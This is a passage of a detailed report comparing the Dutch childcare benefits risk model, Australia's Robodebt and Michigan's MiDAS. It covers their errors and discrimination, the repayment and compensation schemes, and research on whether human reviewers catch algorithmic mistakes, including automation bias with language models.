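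Suspicions from the blacklist did, however, reach the model. Some of the first training examples came from FSV's predecessor, and the office later added the results of checks on people from the watch list. An employee's suspicion of one parent could therefore slightly raise the scores of similar parents.

### The data protection authority and Amnesty

The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017 that the benefits office was recording the second nationalities of Dutch parents in spreadsheets. In July the tax authority replied that it had no such data and did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. Almost two years later the director of the benefits office admitted that the reply was partly wrong and partly incomplete. Investigators visited the office in April 2019 and January 2020, questioned staff and inspected the computer systems. They also obtained eight of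 the model's scorecards from between March 2016 and April 2019, which list the points for each indicator.

In a July 2020 report, the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found three violations. The benefits office had kept the second nationalities of Dutch citizens unnecessarily, used citizenship as an indicator in the model, and used nationality in its search for organised fraud. The regulator also considered the last two discriminatory. Foreign parents are entitled to benefit if they live in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence and only registered whether someone was Dutch. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority over its use of nationality.

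The third violation shows that staff could discriminate without the risk model. In July 2013 an employee requested a monthly overview of all applicants' nationalities to spot unusual increases. In two investigations, after a report of fraud, officials asked for the details of every applicant of a particular nationality.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (October 2021) drew on the authority's report, government documents, parliamentary debates and correspondence with the prime minister's office. It concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling. Amnesty argued that anyone who treats foreign citizenship as a sign of risk assumes that people of some nationalities are more inclined to cheat, and treats them differently because of their ethnicity. It also objected that neither officials nor parents could find out what had raised a score, which made the score impossible to contest.

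One defence against the first charge is that the model looked for errors, not specifically for fraud, and that its citizenship indicator recorded the same "no" for a Swede as for a Bulgarian. But a month after Amnesty's report, the ministry named the Bulgarian fraud as one reason for the indicator, which supports Amnesty's view of what the designers had in mind. The other reason was that foreign parents had difficulty with the forms, which better justified helping them than delaying their payments.

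Officials had regularly evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of the selected cases and the financial results. They did not properly examine what kind of people it selected until late 2019, when they did so for the advisory committee. In January 2025 members of parliament were still asking for a last attempt to reconstruct how the model and its indicators were created, according to a letter by DG Toeslagen (2025).

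### How many of the harmed parents it had selected

In January 2024 the benefits office counted about 5,500 recognised victims of the childcare affair among the more than 80,000 people the model had selected for either benefit. That is about 13 per cent of the 43,000 victims the government had recognised by February 2026. The real share is probably higher, because the government had recognised fewer victims when the office made its count.

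A sample in the Dienst Toeslagen study of December 2024 also points to a higher share. It contained 500 childcare checks prompted by the model, 100 for each of five outcomes, from a stopped benefit to an increase. Depending on the outcome, between 26 and 35 per cent of the checks concerned recognised victims. If this held for all 26,000 childcare checks, some 7,000 to 9,000 would have concerned victims. The number of people would be lower, because the office checked some of them more than once, and even 9,000 people would be only about a fifth of all victims. The sample was small and not purely random, so this is a rough upper estimate.

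So at least four out of five victims had probably never been through a check that the model triggered. Their cases arose from CAF investigations, tip-offs, other checks or the routine annual settlement of benefits. The published figures do not break the cases down by source.

The model also did not necessarily cause the harm to every victim it selected. It may have selected someone only for a check of her rent benefit, or selected a parent whom CAF had already cut off. But its scores were shared more widely than the office had first acknowledged. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model. In April 2022 it reported that a screening team involved in starting those investigations had received the scores. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote in 2023 that the accountancy firm PwC had largely confirmed this wider use and had found that staff also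 shared scores on request within the office. PwC concluded that the use of scores in joint projects with other bodies had not directly led to benefits being reduced or stopped.

### Did the algorithm cause the scandal?

Those who blame the algorithm can point out that families selected for a check were far more likely to be victims than families with childcare benefit in general. In the sample, 146 of the 500 childcare checks, or 29 per cent, concerned recognised victims. Even if all 43,000 victims had come from the 583,000 households that received the benefit at one time, the share among those households would have been about 7 per cent. The actual share was lower, because many more households received the benefit over the years. The model directed these checks mainly at poor and single parents, and disproportionately at foreigners. Without it, some of those families would have escaped attention.

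The opposite view is that the law and the officials who applied it caused the harm, and that the office would have harmed a similar number of people however it had chosen whom to check. The December 2024 study offers a test of this view. Employees who had not handled the model's cases went through 2,400 old files, and two outside professors reviewed the design and the results. For childcare benefit, the employees compared parents selected by the model with parents selected simply because their benefit was high. Of 500 checks in the high-benefit group, 145 concerned recognised victims, almost exactly as many as in the model's group.

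Officials did not treat the cases selected by the model more harshly overall either. They telephoned the parent or someone else involved in 96 of 600 childcare cases selected by the model, compared with 77 of 600 in the other group. When a parent failed to reply in full to a request for documents, they sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases, compared with 14 of 197. Both rates were poor, because the law required a reminder before officials could stop a benefit. However, officials more often marked applicants selected by the model for a check of every future change, in 233 cases compared with 186, although this seldom led to new demands for documents.

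The benefits office was investigating its own conduct and had an interest in the result. It also compared only the steps officials had taken, without judging whether their decisions were right. The second group may have contained many of the same kind of parents, because the largest benefits go to people with low incomes. The study is good evidence that the model was no worse than another crude selection method, but it does not show that the selection was fair.

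Rent benefit allows a second test, because the office used the same kind of model there. After about 67,000 checks of rent benefit, the office applied the label "intent or gross negligence" 612 times (fewer than 1 per cent of cases). After 26,000 checks of childcare benefit, it did so 3,085 times (almost 12 per cent). The label ruled out an affordable payment plan. A likely reason for the difference, which the office itself mentions, is that childcare debts were larger and, in some periods, any debt above a certain amount automatically led to the label. Selection by a model was therefore much more dangerous where debt rules were harsher.

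The timing is also evidence that the algorithm was not the main cause, because parents at De Appelbloesem faced ruinous demands before the model existed. Without the model, the same staff would have checked other applications under the same rule.

So the law and the officials largely determined how severe the harm was, while the model helped determine who suffered it in a minority of cases. The selection was also wrong in itself, whether or not it led to a debt. About 4,000 parents without Dutch citizenship underwent childcare checks after a selection that, for most of those years, counted their citizenship against them. Some of them kept their full benefit. Redress for the childcare affair covers damage from the checks that followed, but as of December 2024 the government had not decided whether to compensate people for the selection itself.

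## Repayment and compensation in both countries

Both governments had to return money and compensate people for the harm the debts caused. Repayment was fairly simple in Australia, because the department knew whose income it had averaged and how much it had collected. The Dutch benefits office had to check, for each family, whether its demand had been wrong. Compensation has been slow in both countries, since it depends on events in people's lives that neither agency recorded.

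### Refunds and the first Australian settlement

Recipients began a class action over Robodebt on 19 November 2019, the day the government announced that it would stop relying on averages alone. They accused the government of unjust enrichment and negligence. The two sides settled in 2020, and the Federal Court approved the agreement in June 2021.

Under that agreement, the government had to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest to certain class members, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The government also promised not to pursue invalid debts. Interest compensates people for the time they were without their money, but not for distress or a lost job. People received no share if the government had never collected money from them.

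TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* lists more than A$720 million in unlawfully claimed debts and A$400 million in unlawful demands in the same deal as the A$112 million. Only the A$112 million was compensation, because the government had no right to the two larger sums. Divided equally among the 400,000 people the article mentions, the compensation comes to A$280 each before legal costs. The government paid it out in 2022.

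### The second settlement

The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the recipients' lawyers did not have when they settled. In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal against the 2021 approval so that the class could add a claim for misfeasance in public office. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains the strict requirements for this claim. An official must have acted beyond their powers while claiming to do their duty. The official must have known, or been recklessly indifferent to, both the lack of power and the likely harm, and the act must have caused damage.

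The parties agreed to a new settlement after two days of mediation in July 2025, before the anti-corruption commission had made its findings. This avoided a trial, which would have depended largely on what individual officials knew, so no court has decided whether any official committed misfeasance. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* attributed the settlement's size to the harm done to vulnerable people. Justice Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026.

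The Australian government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. This includes A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. Omni Bridgeway, a company that helped pay for the appeal, takes A$35 million of the compensation as commission. After some small payments to the people who led the cases, almost A$440 million remains, plus interest.

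About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). If all of them qualified and the scheme paid out the whole amount, they would receive an average of about A$3,500. But some 433,000 people had unlawful debts, so fewer than three in ten have registered. The others missed the final deadline in May 2026 or chose not to register. The government gets back any money the scheme does not spend.

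Eligible claimants can choose between a flat sum and an individual assessment. The flat sum is A$1,750 if the government collected more than they owed, and they don't have to prove anything to get it. Those who never paid, or who owed at least as much as the government took, can get A$1,000 if they show that the unlawful demand caused them loss. People who really were overpaid benefits can therefore still get compensation. The scheme excludes people whose debts were calculated from income details they gave in reply to the first letter.

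An individual assessment can lead to a much larger payment. The scheme covers financial losses, psychiatric illness up to A$50,000, and aggravated damages without a limit. People close to a recipient who died are newly eligible if the debt materially contributed to the death and they developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result. When approving a settlement, Beach wrote that there were "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a Robodebt, though there had been no trial on the cause of any particular death.

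These claimants will wait longest because Gordon Legal, the law firm running the scheme, must assess all individual claims and compare them for consistency before it issues provisional results. Claimants then have 60 days to ask for a reassessment. The firm cannot settle the amounts one by one, because everyone's payment shrinks in proportion if the claims exceed the available money. The evidence before the court was that claimants would probably receive close to the full assessed value.

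The court expected all flat sums to be paid by February 2027 and all individual claims by the end of July 2028. By October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave March 2027 as the date for the last flat sums and mid-2028 as the start of individual payments. Some recipients will therefore receive compensation almost nine years after the government gave up averaging.

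News reports put the total cost of Robodebt at A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of all the unlawful debts (A$1.763 billion) and both settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion in debts that people never paid. Payments to recipients, their lawyers and the administrators come to about A$1.4 billion at most, and more than half of that was the recipients' own money.

### The Dutch repair operation

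The Dutch authorities have recognised as victims more than 43,000 of the roughly 69,000 people who applied for redress. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000 in total, including any childcare benefit that the tax authority wrongly reclaimed. The average is more than €40,000, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*. The government also cancels debts to public bodies and deals with private ones, and municipalities help with matters such as housing or work.

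At that average, payments to 43,000 parents total more than €1.7 billion. The whole operation has cost more, because this sum excludes compensation for further damage, payments to children, debt relief and the staff who assess claims.

For many parents, financial compensation ended with the full assessment. Others had lost a home, a job or their health, and the standard payment did not cover their losses. About 19,000 asked for compensation for this further damage, and about 3,300 had received it by early 2026. There are now four routes to this additional compensation.

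| Route | How it sets the damage | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MijnHerstel ("my repair"), a website opened in December 2025 | Parents indicate their losses; fixed amounts apply | An offer can follow within a month |
| Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel (SGH), a foundation | Parents tell their story; the same fixed amounts apply | An offer takes about three months; some regions have waiting lists |
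| Commissie Werkelijke Schade, the committee on actual damage | Assessment of the actual loss | About 9,000 parents waiting early in the year |
| Individual damage calculation | Exact calculation | Open since late September; details still unclear in December |

The committee would have needed another 15 years to clear its queue, so the government asked the waiting parents to move to the website or the foundation. Four out of five choose the foundation, although the website is faster. Parents who no longer trust the tax authority may well prefer to talk to someone outside it than fill in another online form.

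The government wants to make every entitled parent an offer by the end of 2027. In September 2026 the state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, told parliament that the government would miss this target unless the work sped up, the news programme Hart van Nederland reported. As a legal adviser, Palmen had written the 2017 memo that her managers set aside. SGH was handling about 300 claims a month and needed to handle at least 675. About 1,000 parents had signed up with the foundation, but their cases had gone no further. Palmen announced a task force and called the prospect of new delay disastrous.

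From October 2026, fifteen months remained until the deadline. At the old rate the foundation would deal with 4,500 claims in that time, and at the required rate about 10,100. Without an improvement, more than half the parents it hopes to help by then would still be waiting.

### Why the repair is slow

A benefits official could reclaim a year's benefits by establishing one fact, such as a missing payment. To compensate the parent properly, officials have to find out what she lost and whether the debt caused it. If she lost her home in 2016, the cause may have been the debt, a divorce, illness or all of these. The evidence is years old, and much of it was never in a government file.

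The official records are also difficult to use. One payment is for parents whom the tax authority wrongly labelled as guilty of "intent or gross negligence". The benefits office refused it to one woman because it found no such label in its systems, and she objected that she could not check this. The Council of State had the office's employees demonstrate in court how they searched. The label could appear in several systems, and the office had changed its search method over the years, most recently in March 2026.

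In an interim ruling of 25 November 2026, the judges gave the office ten weeks to investigate and decide again. The office does not have to hand over the whole debt collection file. But if the file contains nothing about a payment plan, the office must explain where and how it looked, and cannot simply answer that there was no label, according to the court's summary, *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie* (Raad van State, 2026). Parents who once had to disprove a debt without knowing what was wrong with their papers have thus had similar difficulty proving that they qualify for redress.

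Objections also take up staff time. Early in 2026, about 7,400 parents were contesting their full assessment, according to Rijksoverheid. Separate desks handled these objections and the claims for further damage. Some parents did not want to sign an agreement on their damage until the office had answered their objection, so delays in answering objections also held up damage claims.

Parents whose decisions are late can ask a court to set a deadline, with a penalty for each day the office exceeds it. In June 2026, however, the Council of State found that decisions on actual damage had become completely stuck and that even very high penalties had not sped them up. It suspended the penalties in these cases for a year. Nieuws.nl's *Raad van State* reported that the many lawsuits over late decisions were probably making parents wait even longer.

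In July, the district court of Midden-Nederland refused to follow this ruling. It held that the law gave judges no power to leave out the penalty and that parents could not enforce a judgment without one. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*, the court gave the office 66 weeks beyond the statutory year, with a penalty of €50 a day after that, up to €15,000. The court also pointed out that the Council of State had itself stressed the value of dissent after the benefits affair. In August, Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reported that a second court, in Gelderland, had also kept imposing penalties.

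*De Raad van State beschermde de overheid. De rechtbank trekt een grens*, an opinion piece on the broadcaster BNNVARA's site Joop, accused the Council of State of adapting citizens' rights to what the office could manage. The criticism has some force, since this court had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. But the penalties had already failed, and an office needs more than money to get more people who can assess claims.

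The Council of State confirmed its position on 2 December 2026. It again set a two-week deadline that it knew was unrealistic, and kept the penalty at zero until 3 June 2027. It admitted this was hard to reconcile with effective legal protection for parents. About 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision on their actual damage, according to the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026). In mid-August the office had been working on only 2,770 of their claims, and it could not tell the judges how long a claim usually took. The queue had hardly changed since early in the year, when there were 19,000 claims (almost 16,000 after subtracting the parents already paid), although new claims had come in.

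### Flat sums and exact damages

A flat sum saves time because nobody has to measure each parent's loss, but it makes compensation less accurate. A parent who had to repay €500 and one who had to repay €5,000 can both receive €30,000, while a parent who lost her house may need several times as much. A high minimum also makes the first decision matter more. Applicants who narrowly fail to qualify miss out on the full €30,000, so they have good reason to object.

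The fixed amounts on the website and at SGH are a compromise that varies with the kinds of loss a parent reports but does not require the assessor to calculate each loss. Parents can ask for an exact calculation if the amounts do not fit their case, for instance because of high medical costs or the closure of a business. Assessors then examine the cause and size of the damage more strictly and may arrive at a lower sum.

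Children also receive flat sums, from €2,000 to €10,000 depending on their age. On 25 November 2026, the same day as the ruling on the label, a court in The Hague held the state liable for the damage one mother's children had suffered. The benefits office had reclaimed, offset or withheld large amounts over eight benefit years. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, the mother had received €197,092 in compensation and her three children €6,000 or €8,000 each, which the state considered enough.

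The judges ruled that liability to the mother did not automatically extend to her children, because the rules the state had broken protect the parent who applies for the benefit. But the Convention on the Rights of the Child obliges the government to consider children's interests in its decisions. The judges found that the state had taken too little account of the children, although it could have foreseen that repeated demands for repayment would leave the whole family in serious need.

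The judges stressed that the case was exceptional and did not make the state liable to every affected child, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. They had too little information to set the damages and urged both sides to settle. The state can appeal once there is a final judgment. On 3 December three members of parliament, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, put questions to the state secretary about both rulings. If other children bring similar claims, courts will have to examine the kind of individual damage that the government could leave aside by paying flat sums.

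Some payments may also have gone to people whom the tax authority had treated correctly. One family received more than €690,000, according to the news digest Welingelichte Kringen, which cites reporting by the newspaper *NRC*. When two of the children sued for more, the court of Midden-Nederland found that the tax authority had not been biased against their mother. She had received almost €50,000 in childcare benefit for 2008 and 2009 without evidence that the children had attended childcare. The government had recognised her as a victim because it assumed that the tax authority had stopped her benefit without warning, but a register of outgoing letters indicated that it had repeatedly asked her for proof.

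*NRC* had earlier reported that thousands of parents might have received compensation on the same mistaken assumption. Government auditors did not examine the register until 2025, when they found it correct and complete. The family's lawyer called the court's reasoning too hasty and expected to appeal. The figure of thousands is an estimate of possible errors, and a register can show that the office sent a letter but not that the parent received or understood it. Still, the case shows the risk of paying compensation before checking the records. Waiting for the audit might have prevented some wrong payments, but it would have delayed compensation for tens of thousands of parents by years.

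### The rate of error and the rate of repair

Under Robodebt, the Australian department sent 20,000 letters a week, or roughly 87,000 a month. The Dutch foundation SGH handles about 300 claims a month, so the department sent nearly 290 letters for every claim SGH handles. The ratio would still be almost 130 to one if SGH reached its target of 675 claims a month.

These numbers show that accusing someone takes much less work than assessing the damage afterwards. The department could produce a letter by comparing two income records, while a claim for damages requires a conversation, evidence and often a lawyer. The department could send more letters by running the program on more files, but the foundation has to find and train more people to handle more claims.

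These figures do not measure how fast either country made and corrected mistakes. Many of the Robodebt letters never led to a debt. SGH is one of several Dutch compensation routes and receives some of the most complicated cases, from parents who have already received at least €30,000. It is fairer to compare figures within one country. The single order in the CAF 11 case affected about 302 parents, as many as SGH now helps in a month.

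Most Dutch debts came from decisions by officials, and those have been the hardest to put right, so the comparison does not prove that automation makes repair slow. The more automated Australian scheme made the same legal error in every averaged debt, so the government could cancel the debts as a group and calculate refunds from its own records. It could not assess claims for illness, lost work or a death in the family this way, so Gordon Legal has to examine them one at a time.

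## Whether human review catches a machine's errors

Wrong debts took years to correct in both countries. The usual proposal for catching such errors before a letter goes out is to have an official check the machine's result. Michigan offers a rare chance to see how much this helps, because the state later re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings, some made by its software alone and others with staff taking part.

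### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find people who had claimed unemployment benefit dishonestly. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how the software compared the wages employers reported each quarter with the weeks in which a person had claimed benefit. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software spread them evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, much as Robodebt spread a year's income over 26 fortnights.

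Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. The software would spread her wages evenly over the quarter and count $500 in every week, including the seven in which she truthfully reported no wages. Robodebt would have given her a debt. In Michigan she could also have been found guilty of fraud, although state law defines fraud as an intentional false statement or omission.

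The software sent her a questionnaire to establish her intention, with a list of answers to choose from on whether she had deliberately given false information and why she thought she was entitled to benefit. People who chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed or certified the claim, received a fraud finding even if they had denied giving false information. So did people who failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Because the software went back six years, many questionnaires went to people who no longer claimed benefit, at old addresses or in online accounts they had little reason to open.

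For an overpayment of $500 or more, the penalty was four times the amount, with interest of 1 per cent a month. The agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, received a demand for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380 because she had not returned the questionnaire. An examiner had looked at her file and opened the fraud case a year earlier, so her case was not fully automated.

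A contractor, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they considered too punitive. This reluctance, which the contractor treated as a problem, had protected some claimants.

### What staff involvement changed

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, four months after claimants sued. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that a first, partial re-examination found 93 per cent of the findings wrong. The Associated Press (2017) put the number of cases at about 22,000, all decided by computer alone. The 93 per cent is still widely quoted, but the final count, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covers more cases and gives a somewhat lower error rate. The last column below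 is calculated from the agency's percentages.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

Findings that an investigator had handled were thus about half as likely to be wrong, by the agency's own later judgment. Investigators still let through about 9,900 accusations that the agency withdrew.

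A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The percentages therefore measure how often fraud findings were reversed, and the share of repayment claims that were wrong may be lower.

The reversal rates also don't measure exactly what the investigators contributed. Nobody assigned cases to the investigators at random, and the agency may have sent them the cases with better evidence. The examiners also overturned every finding that rested only on a missing reply. If most of those cases were in the computer-decided group, its reversal rate would have been higher whatever the investigators did. An earlier notice from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017),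 explains that cases with staff involvement had also included contact with the claimant, so some of the improvement may have come from what claimants told the staff.

Even the division between the two groups is uncertain. The agency classed 64 per cent of the re-examined cases as decided by computer, but the district court cites the agency's estimate that only about 14.8 per cent of fraud findings might have come from "auto-adjudication". The two figures probably rest on different definitions, since the process had several stages and either the software or an employee could carry out almost any of them.

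The reasons for the reversals help show which errors staff could catch. By May 2017 the agency had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72 per cent of the reversals, or nearly 5,000, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed this practice. In another 15 per cent, about 1,000 cases, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information.

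Staff had let the averaging through because they followed the same rules as the software. When they decided fraud cases themselves, they used the same "logic trees", or chains of if-then questions, so an employee who followed one carefully would reach the same answer as the software. A reviewer with the same instructions can notice a mistyped figure or a letter in the wrong file, but has no reason to notice that the instructions are wrong. The Australian staff who raised averaged debts by hand in 2015 were in much the same position.

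After August 2015, trained staff made all fraud decisions in Michigan, and a new state law barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification. Mistakes still reached appeal. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41 per cent of cases. That figure is a poor guide to the average decision, because it covers decisions of every kind, includes only those that people appealed, and often reflects facts the agency had never seen. But it is a reminder that human decisions can also be overturned when someone reviews them with new evidence.

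### Who answered for MiDAS

Even when officials add little to the accuracy of decisions, their involvement can make it harder for people to show that they all suffered the same wrong. In the lawsuits, claimants first alleged that no human took part in the fraud decisions, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, repeated that description in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The claimants later abandoned that allegation and argued that the staff's checks had been cursory. The district court then refused to let about 67,000 people sue as one group, because software and staff had handled their cases differently and the consequences had also differed.

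In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors had qualified immunity, which protects American officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the agency took any money, and the majority found no earlier ruling that such notices were inadequate. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending.

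Claimants did better in a separate case against the state. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He objected on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway, and three months later accepted that he had been entitled to his benefit. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that people could claim damages from the state for such a violation of their constitutional right to due process. The three dissenters thought damages should not be available here, and two of them argued that only the legislature could create such a remedy.

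The state then settled for $20 million. A court gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). People from whom the agency had first taken money before a cut-off date received nothing, Michigan Public (2022) reported. About 3,000 of the roughly 40,000 people whom the system wrongly accused share the money, according to the University of Michigan's public policy programme STPP (2024). An equal split would give each about $6,700 before legal costs. The agency had separately begun to refund $20.8 million after its re-examination.

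### Why people follow bad advice

Michigan's investigators may simply have obeyed their instructions. But even people who are free to disagree with a machine sometimes accept its output when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. A 2010 review by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found this bias in aviation, medicine and military work. The review attributed it to limited human attention, since people with several tasks to monitor check less carefully the ones that already seem to be automated.

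Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether the same thing happens in government decisions. They asked participants in the Netherlands to make a decision about the employment of school teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people trusted machines too much, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

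Participants were not more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's, either in the first experiment, with 605 participants, or in the second, with 904. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a bias Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. It was about as strong when the advice came from a human expert.

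The first result shows only that people did not trust the algorithm more than they trusted an expert. A reviewer who accepts bad predictions from both will still let the algorithm's mistakes through. Selective adherence also means that these mistakes may fall mainly on people who already face prejudice, even if the reviewer overrules the machine fairly often.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal had become a national issue. They did not trust the algorithm more than the expert either, and this time they showed no selective adherence. The two researchers suggest that the scandal, which they see as an example of the bias found in the second experiment, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to confirm without a similar group tested before the scandal. Civil servants may also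 have answered a survey on this subject more carefully than they would handle one of many files in a working day.

Selective adherence only partly explains the Dutch scandal. The officials who checked the selected files did not see the risk scores, so they could not follow high scores for some parents and ignore them for others. However, they could bring the same stereotypes to a file whose heading marked it as high risk.

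Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes this as algorithm aversion, in which people may prefer human judgment even when the evidence clearly shows that the algorithm is more accurate.

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as correct them. Suppose a machine handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60 of those but also overturns 45 of the 900 correct results, so the total number of errors falls only from 100 to 85. If every result is a demand for money, this may still be worthwhile, because a debt the state wrongly drops usually does less damage than one it wrongly pursues. But an agency that counts only the 60 corrections will think its reviewers are much better than they are.

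### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, draws a more radical conclusion from such research. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world that required or recommended human oversight of the algorithms governments use. Of these, 23 were proposed or enacted laws. By oversight he means a person's judgment at the moment of decision, as when a judge chooses whether to follow a computer's recommendation to release a defendant before trial.

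He finds two flaws in such rules. First, most of the research, in his reading, suggests that people cannot reliably do what the rules require. Second, and as a result, counting their presence as a safeguard makes a faulty system look acceptable. Governments can then adopt algorithms they would otherwise have had to reject, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the employee who approved the result.

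Green would let government use algorithms without leaving the decision to them. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is suitable at all and produce evidence that the planned human check works. A system that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy would fail at this stage, however many people supervised it. The agency would then have to publish the justification, and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

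The Michigan case supports much of this. After the scandal, the state began requiring human verification, but that alone would not have ended the averaging of quarterly wages, because staff had relied on averaged wages too. The Dutch government offered the kind of comfort Green warns against when it said that staff had assessed citizens by hand after the model selected them. That was true, but those staff were applying the all-or-nothing rule.

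The Michigan figures are also the best evidence against Green's argument. Accusations failed half as often where an investigator had been involved, and even if much of that gap came from the choice of cases, it is hard to believe that claimants would have been better off without an investigator. The Dutch experiments give less support to the idea that officials are especially gullible towards computers than his summary of the research would suggest. An unreliable check can still prevent thousands of errors. Green's argument is strongest against governments that use human review as a reason to accept a system they have not tested.

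Robodebt exposes a weakness in Green's own remedy. Approval in advance depends on what officials disclose, and the Australian cabinet committee approved a proposal that falsely claimed income would be assessed the same way as before. A published justification would have been harder to falsify, since lawyers outside the government could have compared it with the Social Security Act. But some faults appear only in actual cases, as when the software counted income twice because an employer's name did not match. Green's procedure would therefore also need people to review cases after the system has started. Governments have still continued to write human oversight into law.

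### Language models and time pressure

The systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands produced a sum, a score or a finding. A large language model can also write a fluent explanation of why a claim looks suspicious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its strength varies with the task, the interface design and how accountable people are for the result. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* points out that a language model gives advice on very different subjects in the same voice, so a user who cannot check the facts in a field can tell little from the tone about whether the advice is sound.

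A page of reasoning from a model could be harder for a benefits official to check than the output of older software. An official can check an averaged income against a few payslips, but a page of reasoning may contain ten statements that each need checking against the file. If the same model has also summarised the file, an official who reads only the summary is checking the model's advice against the model's own summary, and any document the model overlooked will be missing from both.

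Time pressure probably makes this worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions in pathology, found that the AI's predictions influenced people's final judgments more when they were short of time. More experienced professionals relied on the system less, although they might ignore accurate advice as a result. Reliance on the system rose with people's confidence in their decisions, so an agency could not safely use its reviewers' confidence to decide which cases need a second review.

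None of this research timed officials while they checked a language model's advice on a benefit claim, and pathologists have years of training in the judgment being tested. The size of the effect could be quite different in a benefits office. Its direction is still a reason for caution, because agencies usually buy such tools to save time, and a manager may give reviewers fewer minutes per case when a recommendation is already written.

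### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can correct a result only with evidence that does not come from the machine. In Michigan this meant a weekly wage record or a conversation with the claimant. Employers were often unwilling to supply weekly figures, so during the re-examination the agency reversed the finding unless the figures arrived. Under MiDAS, missing information had counted against the claimant. The change probably improved accuracy as much as any extra care by the examiners, because they could no longer fill a gap in the evidence with an assumption.

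The reviewer also has to know how the machine reached its result. A reviewer who sees "$6,500 for the quarter, divided by 13" is more likely to ask when the person worked than one who sees only the word "fraud". Reviewers who see the machine's conclusion too early may anchor on it and adjust too little. An agency could reduce that risk by having them note their own view of the file first.

Authority depends partly on rules and partly on what managers reward. An employee who must follow a logic tree has no real power to overrule it, and one whose manager complains only about missed fraud will soon learn to confirm accusations. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and take in more information, and direct contact with those affected might encourage this. The designers of MiDAS and Robodebt instead reduced contact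 with claimants because it took up staff time.

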